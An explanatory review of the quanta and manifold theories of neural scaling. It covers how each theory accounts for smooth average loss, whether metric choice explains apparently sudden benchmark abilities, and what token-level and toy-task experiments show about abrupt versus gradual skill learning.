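# What the quanta and manifold theories of scaling imply for predicting sudden AI capabilities

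## The quanta and manifold theories, and what each says about a single ability

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to one and large when it is close to zero. The average loss over millions of tokens falls very regularly as engineers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training text or training steps. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. For model size, it usually takes the form L(N) = E + A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters, A is a constant, and E is a floor that no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets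 how fast the loss approaches the floor.

The exponents are small. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured an exponent of about 0.076 for language, in a fit that left out the floor. With that exponent, a model ten times larger has an average loss about 16 percent lower.

Particular abilities do not seem to improve as smoothly as average loss. In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and listed apparent cases. A developer can therefore extrapolate a model's average loss before training it and still not know what the model will be able to do. To explain how average loss can fall smoothly while some abilities appear suddenly, we need to know why scaling laws hold, and nobody has settled that. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the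 causes poorly understood and lists at least three distinct explanations. The quanta theory and the manifold theory are the two that people most often apply to sudden abilities.

### The quanta theory

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a model knows comes in indivisible pieces. They call the pieces quanta, after Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be a single fact, or the skill of continuing a numbered sequence. They make three assumptions:

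1. Predicting text breaks down into a countable set of quanta, and a model has either learned a given quantum or not learned it.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful first. Scaling up only takes a model further down the list.
3. The use frequencies of the quanta, meaning the share of tokens each one helps to predict, follow a power law. The k-th quantum on the list helps with a share p_k ∝ k^−(α+1).

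The scaling law follows in a few lines. Suppose that each token depends on a single quantum. Tokens whose quantum the model has learned cost it a loss of a, and all other tokens cost it a larger loss b. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has the average loss

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The sum in the last bracket is the share of text that needs quanta the model hasn't yet learned. Approximating it by the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity shows that the loss above the floor a shrinks as n^−α. Each newly learned quantum makes a small step in the loss curve, and many of these steps together look like a smooth line. Michaud and colleagues also let a and b vary from quantum to quantum, and in the cases they worked through, they still get a power law, sometimes with a logarithmic correction.

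"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that every quantum takes up the same capacity, C parameters. A network of N parameters then holds N/C quanta, and the loss falls as N^(−α). The paper also assumes that a model learns a quantum once the training text contains τ examples that use it. A text of D tokens contains about D × p_k examples for quantum k, where p_k is its use frequency, so the model learns that quantum when D = τ/p_k. The last quantum learned from D tokens therefore has a rank n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Since the loss falls as n^(−α), it falls with data as D^(−α/(α+1)). The data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent because each new quantum takes up the same capacity as the last but is rarer, so learning it requires more text. With α = 0.35, learning twice as many quanta takes twice the parameters and about two and a half times the data. In a single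 pass through the text, the loss falls with training steps by the same formula as with data, if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its use frequency.

This gives a test with nothing left to adjust, because the measured parameter exponent determines the predicted data exponent. The best-known measurements come from Chinchilla, a set of training runs that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024, and Brill compares the two results in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). Michaud and colleagues supply a third pair of exponents from Pythia, a family of open models.

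| Measurement | Parameter exponent | Data exponent predicted by the quanta theory | Data exponent measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refitted | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 (training steps) |

The original Chinchilla exponents fit the relation reasonably well. Michaud and colleagues noted that they lay a little closer to their formula than to plain equality, though they judged the evidence across all studies too messy to decide. The refitted exponents fit much worse. Even allowing for the error on the parameter exponent, the formula predicts a data exponent between 0.25 and 0.27, well below the refitted 0.37. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the data again and got nearly the same pair, 0.347 and 0.367. When they fitted each model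 size separately, the data exponent varied between roughly 0.3 and 0.6, which is still above the prediction. In the Pythia row the data exponent is below the prediction, but this result deserves little weight because the parameter exponent comes from a fit without the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues show that omitting the floor cuts the exponent for those models nearly in half.

The Chinchilla refit is evidence against the predicted relation between parameters and data, but it is less clear how much it counts against quanta themselves. The relation requires discrete skills, but it also requires every quantum to have the same size and the same threshold. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on a toy task built from discrete subtasks, and even there the exponent for training steps was about 0.45, where the formula gave 0.29. Skills can evidently be discrete even when the relation between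 parameters and data is wrong.

### The manifold theory

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) base their theory of scaling on the geometry of data. A network represents a stretch of text as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The points for real text lie on a lower-dimensional surface within that space, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. This surface is called the data manifold, and its number of dimensions is the intrinsic dimension, d. On this view, a model approximates a single smooth function on the manifold, and a larger model approximates it more finely.

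If a d-dimensional cube is cut into N small cells, roughly one for each parameter, each cell has side length s = N^(−1/d). Inside each cell the network approximates the function by a flat piece, since networks of the common ReLU type compute functions made of flat pieces. A flat piece differs from a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s². Mean squared error grows with the square of this difference, as does the loss used for language when the difference is small, so the loss above the floor is proportional to s⁴, which is N^(−4/d).

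An exponent of 0.076 then implies d = 4/0.076, or about 53. In 53 dimensions, halving the side of the cells would take 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) times as many parameters. Making a model a hundred thousand times larger shrinks the side by only about a fifth. In the theory, scaling curves stay straight for so long because the resolution hardly changes over any range of model sizes that anyone can afford to train.

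Sharma and Kaplan also estimated d directly for language. They ran text through a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, took 10,000 vectors of activity from its layers and measured the distances between nearest neighbours. This gave a dimension of at least 90. That result is compatible with the theory because N^(−4/d) is only a bound, and a function with simple structure can be learned faster, giving an exponent larger than 4/90. But an inequality that loose confirms little, and they say they would have preferred to find equality. Their estimator also becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens it gave a dimension of about 7, which they take as a sign that one number may not describe the manifold of language. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, which does allow for a floor, would imply a d of about 11, even further from 90.

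The theory is more accurate where the experimenter controls the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random functions of 2 to 19 inputs, and the results followed the 4/d rule closely. Small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 images also fitted it well. The theory can still fail on simple problems. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained networks to compute y = x², where d = 1 and the predicted exponent is 4. The loss of the ReLU networks fell at that rate at first, then slowed to an exponent of 1. Liu and Tegmark have since called their explanation of the slower rate questionable, but they stand by the measurement.

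*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to data. If D training examples are spread over the manifold, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). A smooth model that is right at that example cannot be far wrong at the new point, so the loss falls as a power of D, again with an exponent inversely proportional to d. This holds when the model is large enough that its size does not limit performance. If model size is fixed and the amount of data grows very large, the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1, regardless of the data. In the linear models that Bahri and colleagues solved exactly, the parameter and data exponents are equal. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, fit that result much better than they fit the quanta formula. This is only modest support for the manifold theory, since several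 other accounts of scaling also predict equal exponents.

### What follows for one ability

The quanta theory's derivation does not imply that abilities appear suddenly, nor does the manifold theory's derivation imply that every ability improves steadily.

The law N^−4/d describes the average loss over the whole manifold. A skill such as multiplying three-digit numbers occupies a tiny patch of it, so the loss on that patch could stay level for a long time and then drop without visibly changing the average. To conclude that every task improves smoothly, we must also assume that the function is about equally smooth in every patch, and that the network spreads its capacity so that its resolution improves at a similar rate in all of them. Sharma and Kaplan claim neither. They do assume that performance changes smoothly when the resolution changes by a moderate factor, which would make progress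 on single tasks very gradual if it held in every patch, but they apply this assumption only to the overall loss. They also consider a manifold shaped like a pancake, with a thin direction that only very large models can resolve. They raise it as a reason why a scaling law might break down, but an ability that depended on the thin direction would look much like an emergent one.

Sharma and Kaplan model how loss changes with scale, but leave open how scale affects quantities that training does not directly optimise, such as test accuracy.

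The quanta theory also allows an ability to improve either gradually or suddenly. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum, in which case its loss drops at a single scale. They call it polygenic if it depends on several quanta that models learn at different scales, in which case its loss falls in small steps that may be indistinguishable from a smooth decline. A whole task likewise improves abruptly if it depends on one quantum or on several that are close together in the learning order, and gradually if its quanta are far apart. Most of the tokens that Michaud and colleagues examined in real text improved at several scales, so by their account sudden drops are the exception.

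Because of this flexibility, the quanta theory can fit any curve after the fact, as long as nobody can list the quanta behind a task in advance. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" calls the discreteness of everything a model learns probably its riskiest assumption, and it grants that a smooth underlying process might explain gradual curves more simply than many hidden quanta. Still, the theory gives a rule for when a skill should appear, which the manifold theory does not. Quantum k arrives at D = τ/p_k, so a skill needed a tenth as often in the training text should take ten times as much text to learn. The rule treats quanta as independent, although some skills presumably build on others, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

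### Both theories in one model

Brill derives both theories from a single model of the data. The model treats every possible input as a point on a lattice with many dimensions, and joins two neighbouring points whenever the same rule gives the right answer at both. Brill places the joins at random, arguing that the format in which a general-purpose learner receives its data has no particular relation to the structure of the world behind the data. Percolation theory, the branch of statistical physics that deals with randomly connected lattices, then describes the clusters that form, which depend on the fraction of neighbours that are joined. At a certain critical fraction there are clusters of all sizes, and their sizes follow a power law. Each cluster is a quantum, a set of inputs that one rule can handle. The model thus yields the power-law use frequencies that Michaud and colleagues had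 to assume, and gives α = 1 if the data space has at least six dimensions. Above the critical fraction a single giant cluster dominates, and the task becomes approximating one function on one manifold.

The implication for a single ability depends on how a model learns within each cluster. Each cluster is a small manifold with an intrinsic dimension of 4, and a model has to approximate the rule on it gradually. A model that uses its capacity well allocates it first to the largest cluster. When starting on the second cluster would help more than further refining the first, it begins the second while continuing to refine the first, and it adds later clusters in the same way. For ReLU-type networks at the critical point, the k-th cluster gets capacity proportional to 1/k. The loss on any one cluster therefore stays level until the model is large enough to give that cluster some capacity, then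 declines as a power law, without a sudden drop.

Brill concludes that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, so even a monogenic task may show no noticeable jump. An abrupt gain is still possible at the smallest model size that begins to learn the relevant cluster. If this is right, skills can be discrete and still mostly arrive gradually.

There is little evidence for the model itself so far. Brill tested it on simulated clusters, using a nearest-neighbour predictor instead of a neural network, and the loss followed the predicted curves over 50 random runs. For language models, it predicts a data exponent of 0.5, against the measured 0.37. Brill takes the difference to mean that language models could still learn more efficiently from data, but it could equally mean that the prediction is wrong. The predicted parameter exponent is 1 if capacity grows with the parameter count and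 about 0.39 if it grows with the width of the network. The second figure is close to the measured 0.35, but Brill only conjectures the link to width.

### Two results from 2026

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from measurable properties of text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. With little data, sampling noise hides the weak correlations at long distances, so a model can use only a short stretch of preceding text. This usable stretch grows with the number of training tokens P as P^(1/(2β)). When the model can use n preceding tokens, the uncertainty about the next token declines towards its limit as n^−γ. Together these imply that the loss above its floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). The formula predicts an exponent of 0.185 for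 TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Models trained from scratch on each came out close to both predictions. The experiments were small, with usable stretches of a few tens of tokens, and it is an open question whether the rule holds for models that read hundreds of thousands. The derivation needs power laws for correlations and uncertainty, but it doesn't use a list of skills.

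Experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues pose a problem for both theories. They trained small language-model networks to predict the next node in random walks over a random graph of about 8,000 nodes. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law, yet the loss fell as a power law, with exponents of about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data. If each step from node to node counts as a quantum, the quanta are all about equally common, so the quanta theory predicts that a model would learn them at almost the same time. Barkeshli and colleagues also consider the manifold theory inapplicable here, since a sequence of discrete tokens has no obvious manifold. This objection is weakened by the fact that Sharma and Kaplan look for the manifold in the network's internal activity, not in the tokens. Barkeshli and colleagues also acknowledge that power laws might develop inside the network even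 when the data have none. Still, if training on random transitions can produce a smooth fall in average loss, such a fall is poor evidence for either theory.

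## Sudden jumps on benchmarks and the choice of metric

The debate about sudden abilities began with benchmark scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) compiled results from several model families, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Most tasks used few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues plotted each score against training compute, measured in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in training. On many tasks the score stayed near chance while compute grew by orders of magnitude, then rose well above chance.

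One of these tasks combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models began scoring above chance at about 2×10^22 training FLOPs (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA models at about 10^23 (68 billion). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5×10^23 did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models remained at chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, but PaLM later scored above chance at 2.5×10^24 FLOPs without the redesign they had proposed.

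Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these gains by extrapolating from smaller models, whose scores showed no sign of them. They did not claim that each ability appears at a fixed scale. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not. They suggested better training data as one possible reason.

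Wide gaps between model sizes can also hide whether a score climbed steadily or jumped. The Gopher results include models with 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters but none in between, and the larger one took about 43 times as much compute to train.

### How a metric can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many sudden jumps on benchmarks come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with model size. Exact match counts an answer as right only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, a ten-token answer is right with probability p^10, which stays near zero until p is fairly high. Token edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the answer. For the same ten-token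 answer, it is roughly 10 × (1 − p), so it improves linearly with p.

The table shows this for a ten-token answer. The loss is −ln p, in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The last two columns give the number of parameters needed, relative to a model with p = 0.5, if the loss on this task falls towards zero as a power law. One column uses the original Chinchilla exponent, and the other uses the older exponent from Kaplan and colleagues.

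| p | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens | Parameters, exponent 0.34 | Parameters, exponent 0.076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 | 28 | 3×10^6 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 35% | 1 | 250 | 6×10^10 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% | 0.1 | 260,000 | 1.6×10^24 |

Exact match rises late, but with these exponents it doesn't rise quickly. Raising it from 0.1 to 35 percent takes 250 times as many parameters in one case and 60 billion times as many in the other. A forecast therefore needs the task's own exponent, and the exponent for average loss is a poor substitute.

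GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition rose faster than the formula predicts with an exponent of 0.34 or 0.076. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites scores of 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. Under the formula, the logarithm of the exact-match score is proportional to the loss per token, so the length of the answer cancels out when we compare two models. For the score to rise from 8 to 80 percent, the loss per token must have fallen about elevenfold while the parameter count grew about thirteenfold, which implies an exponent of roughly 0.9. With an exponent of 0.34, the score would have reached only about 35 percent, and with 0.076, about 13 percent.

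This estimate is rough, because the digits of a sum aren't independent and some sums are harder than others, but the gap is large. Exact match can explain this jump only if the loss on addition fell much faster than average loss, and the choice of metric doesn't explain why that would happen.

### The tests behind the critique

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, using OpenAI's publicly available GPT-3 models. Under exact match, the models showed a sharp jump when the answer was four or five digits long. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance made the improvement look gradual.

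They also tested whether the smaller models' true accuracy was zero. A model that is right 0.1 percent of the time will usually get nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so it scores the same as a model with no ability. With many more test questions, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

The larger samples are good evidence that small models had some ability that the original tests missed. The evidence that this ability improved smoothly with scale is weaker, because only four models were available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The main improvement came between the last two, which differ in size by a factor of 26, and four models are too few to establish whether the change between those sizes was gradual.

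Berti and colleagues further object that partial credit may reward something other than the ability to add. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, the edit distance is only one token, although the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that the plots from the larger samples use a logarithmic scale for accuracy, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look modest.

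Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query many of the models, so they analysed those models' published BIG-Bench results. They used an emergence score, which divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. Of 39 metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in a separate list that Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

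The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret alone, since a widely used metric will account for many cases of any kind. Berti and colleagues also consider the cutoff for the emergence score, which they give as 100, too strict. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get an emergence score of only 8.5. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on the LaMDA family. They took tasks on which performance jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

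Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where researchers had not reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead scored each network by how many images had an error below a fixed cutoff, the score rose sharply at a particular size. They got a similar result with networks that classified handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly.

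These experiments show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but not that this happened in every reported case. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have real emergent abilities.

The critique also assumes that the loss per token on each task falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues justify this partly with scaling laws, but those laws describe only average loss. Smooth loss on every task would fit the manifold theory well but would not establish it, because the quanta theory also predicts smooth improvement on polygenic tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues call the quanta theory a very interesting hypothesis and leave open whether it explains emergent abilities.

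### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Before the critique appeared, Wei and colleagues had rescored three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, using metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. These metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues later simulated both and found that they, too, can change sharply when the error rate per token changes only a little. So a jump under BLEU or ROUGE doesn't show that the underlying improvement was sudden.

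Du and colleagues (2024), whose work Berti and colleagues review, offer better evidence. They tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on two standard benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. The jumps persisted under two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option.

Even where the metric fully explains a jump, the jump may still matter in practice. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak gives the example of an athlete whose jumping height improves steadily with training but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle, especially long chains of reasoning in which one wrong step ruins the result. Researchers could forecast performance on such a task from the success rate of each step if they knew the steps, but Barak notes that they often don't know them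 until a model has solved the task.

### Multiple-choice questions

The p^10 argument doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. The jump must then come from the correct option overtaking the others in probability, and the loss on the correct option is a surprisingly poor predictor of when that will happen.

Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score had jumped, and found that on all six the loss was already falling at model sizes where the score was still near chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks, however, the average log-probability of the wrong options rose along with that of the correct one. The two separated only at a larger size, and accuracy then improved substantially.

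Their explanation is that larger models give fewer extreme probabilities. A model that picks one of two options at random and gives it 99 percent probability is right half the time, with an average loss of about 2.3 nats. A model that gives each option 50 percent is right just as often, but its loss is only 0.69. The average log-probability of the wrong option rises as much as that of the right one, so loss can fall smoothly and by a large amount without the model getting better at answering the questions.

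Eric Michaud, first author on the original quanta paper, replied to the mirage critique in January 2026 with a different explanation of why the probabilities of the options rise together. A model may first learn the format of the test, including that one of the listed options should come next, which raises the probability of every option, right or wrong. It may acquire the knowledge needed to choose between them later. The loss on the correct option would then start falling well before the model had any of that knowledge, even if the knowledge arrived in one step.

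Michaud's explanation works when the model can spread its probability over its whole vocabulary, but not when researchers rescale the probabilities so that the listed options add up to one, because that removes any gain from learning the format. Wei and colleagues' explanation covers that case, so both explanations may be needed. Michaud says some of the reported losses still puzzle him, and he now prefers what he calls the "weak quanta hypothesis", which is easier to reconcile with puzzling results because it rules out fewer of them.

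Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed up the mirage paper with *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which tested five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score tracked training compute across the models in a family. To trace the problem through the scoring procedure, they repeated the measurement at every stage from the model's raw log-probability for the correct option to its final accuracy.

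On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities across the available options reduced that share to about 40 percent. Converting the result to a Brier score changed little, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

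Predictability is lost because accuracy also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. If a model gives the correct option out of four a probability of 0.4, it is right when the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly and wrong when all of it falls on one alternative. For any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These variations do not cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends on which option has the highest probability in each question.

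This result qualifies the 2023 paper's recommendation of continuous metrics as probably better for forecasting. Switching to the Brier score can remove a visible jump, but the score can still be hard to predict. The result is also a reason to be cautious about the 90 percent figure. If part of the rise in log-probability comes from learning the format, as Michaud suggests, then some of the most predictable progress is in learning the format rather than in science.

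Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that a flat average score can also hide opposite trends. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As compute increased, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again. On the hardest questions, it fell and then rose. The early trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score barely moved until performance on the easiest questions began to rise again. Five BIG-Bench tasks showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

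One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't" flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct option and 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the negation. Wu and Lo suggest that models first get better at a simpler, misleading version of such questions. In terms of quanta, the model would have learned the physics first, and this would have hurt its score until it learned to handle the negation.

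But their sorting method may exaggerate the pattern. Wu and Lo measured a question's difficulty by how well the models too small to show the jump did on it. If those models were still guessing but became more confident as they grew, their scores would appear to improve on the questions they happened to guess well, which would count as easy, and to get worse on the others, which would count as hard.

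Cancellation also doesn't explain every jump. Wu and Lo used a continuous score based only on the correct option's share of the probability. Under that score, overall improvement was smooth on a Persian question-answering task but still sharp on MMLU and arithmetic.

### Why benchmark curves cannot separate the theories

A sharp rise in a score could mean that the model has just learned a missing quantum, or that a smooth improvement has reached the point where it affects the metric. A gradual rise is just as ambiguous, since both theories allow for one.

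Testing more models doesn't necessarily reveal sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang analysed two sets of open models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, on twelve benchmarks in total. None of the benchmarks showed a sharp transition. But the models differed in architecture and training, so performance could have jumped at a different size for each kind of model, and the combined curve would still have looked gradual.

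Random variation between training runs also makes benchmark curves harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues (2026), also covered in the survey, trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on counting and addition tasks, changing only the random starting point. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs fell into two clusters, one that largely failed and one that largely succeeded. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. A benchmark curve normally has one run per size, so it can look sudden or gradual depending on which cluster each run lands in.

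They also continued training two partly reset Qwen models, with 80 random starting points, and found more than one cluster in the loss on MMLU questions, a continuous measure. The two theories are especially hard to tell apart here because each run seems either to have learned the skill or not, as the quanta theory would suggest, while the average over runs could improve as smoothly as the manifold theory would suggest.

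Before researchers call an ability emergent, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that they use a continuous score where they can, separate questions by difficulty, vary the prompts, remove the solved examples, and look for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump. These checks can expose many false jumps, but they don't settle which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in how a model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, lists that question as open. To test the two theories against each other, researchers need to measure the loss on the tokens that depend on a skill, at model sizes or training steps close enough together to show whether the loss falls suddenly or gradually.

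## Loss on single tasks and single tokens

Whether a network learns skills suddenly is easiest to see in an artificial task, where the experimenter decides what there is to learn. Michaud and colleagues built one called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a one, and its position identifies one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three positions among the other 100 bits, and the right answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The network has to learn from examples which positions count. The subtasks stand in for quanta, and their frequencies follow a power law, with subtask k making up a share of the data proportional to k^−1.4.

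The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask the loss stayed level and then fell quickly to almost zero, generally earlier for more common subtasks. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, close to a power law, with more training steps, more data or a wider network. The networks learned rare subtasks somewhat sooner than the theory predicts. The number of steps needed to learn a subtask grew as p_k^−0.81, where p_k is the subtask's frequency, so a subtask one tenth as common took about 6.5 times as many steps instead of ten.

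Sudden learning of the parts can therefore produce a smooth average. But the parity task almost guarantees that each part is learned suddenly. A network that has found two of the three positions that determine the answer still does no better than chance, because the third bit flips the answer half the time. Partial knowledge is usually more useful for predicting text, where knowing only that the next word is a noun already lowers the loss.

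Even when networks learn parity suddenly, some of their progress is gradual. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on single parity problems to study the plateau before success. Their analysis indicates that, from the start, training pushes slightly harder on the weights attached to the relevant bits than on the others, and the difference builds up step by step. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat. If training were a random search for the relevant bits, a few lucky runs would have succeeded almost at once, but none of a million did. The paper also proves that a simplified network spends nearly all the time before success with an error rate of at least 49 percent.

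"Learned or not learned" is thus a good description of the loss on this task but not of the weights. The plateau also depends on the network. Two of the wider networks that Barak and colleagues tried, which used an unusual polynomial activation, had no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the start. In the other networks, an engineer could have predicted the drop by watching the weights, but those networks had only one thing to learn, whereas a language model's weights change for thousands of reasons at once.

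Skills that build on one another produce a different curve. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining a parity of its own with a parity that all the tasks shared. The answer was 0 only if both parities were 1. A network that has learned only the task's own parity can predict the answer with certainty when that parity is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, so its loss should settle at half a bit. On the task they highlight, the loss levelled off almost exactly there, then dropped again when the network learned the shared parity. The loss on a polygenic task, one that depends on several quanta, can fall in visible steps when the task has two parts and no noise, but with many parts the steps would be hard to distinguish from a gradual decline.

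Minniti and colleagues also revise the theory's rule for when a network learns a quantum. In their version, the learning time is proportional to the quantum's difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by how often the quantum is used. Computing x^8, for instance, is hard to learn directly but easier for a network that can already square. Use frequency alone therefore doesn't determine which quanta are learned first. It still has a large enough effect that changing only how often the network saw the combined tasks reversed the order in which it learned simple and combined tasks.

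Minniti and colleagues then looked for quanta that they had not built in, using a small Transformer that learned to turn digits into English number names. They found 13 candidates, most of which the network acquired in separate bands between about 250 and 1,500 training steps. The method assumes that a prediction either uses a quantum or doesn't, but it doesn't force learning to happen in steps, so the timing is a real finding. However, the task has a short, known procedure. They have not tried the method on ordinary text, where they think complex skills may develop gradually.

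### Token losses in the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues ran the first test on ordinary text in the 2023 quanta paper. They recorded the loss of each of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The models had from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens to and from vectors.

Token losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. The rest covered a wide range, and most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. If every token depended on one quantum, and every quantum lowered the loss by the same amount, the losses would have fallen into two groups, learned and unlearned. The results rule out this simplest version of the quanta theory, but not a version in which the losses before and after learning differ from quantum to quantum.

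The finding that loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, while loss on only some drops at a single size, was a judgement based on inspecting many curves. Each model was on average 2.6 times larger than the one before, so a drop between two neighbouring sizes looks sharp on the plot even if it would take more than a doubling of model size to complete.

Michaud and colleagues used gradients to find the quanta. A token's gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. If a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, then grouped the tokens by how similar their gradients were. Many of the clusters made sense. One, for example, contained different numbers that each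 continued a sequence.

If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank in the same way as the quanta's use frequencies. The Pythia scaling exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic plot of size against rank. The measured slope was −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2.

This agreement is weak evidence. On multitask sparse parity, where the true slope is −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1, an error nearly twice the gap between −1.08 and −1.24. The prediction is also uncertain because the exponent came from a fit without a floor, and including one would move the predicted slope to roughly −1.16. The method also puts each token in a single cluster, although most tokens seem to need several quanta.

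### Sharp drops and random seeds

Michaud and colleagues pointed out a more basic problem with the token curves. They had one trained model at each size, and chance can make a single model unusually good or bad at a particular token. Among 10 million tokens, some will show a sharp drop by luck, and a search for the sharpest drops will pick those out. To correct for this, they proposed training several models at each size from different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and other chance elements of training.

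Michaud reported a check of this kind in the January 2026 reply to the mirage critique. On many tokens chosen because their loss dropped sharply, models trained from other seeds had already made partial progress. Some of the best examples of sudden learning in real text were therefore sharp partly because of the particular models they came from.

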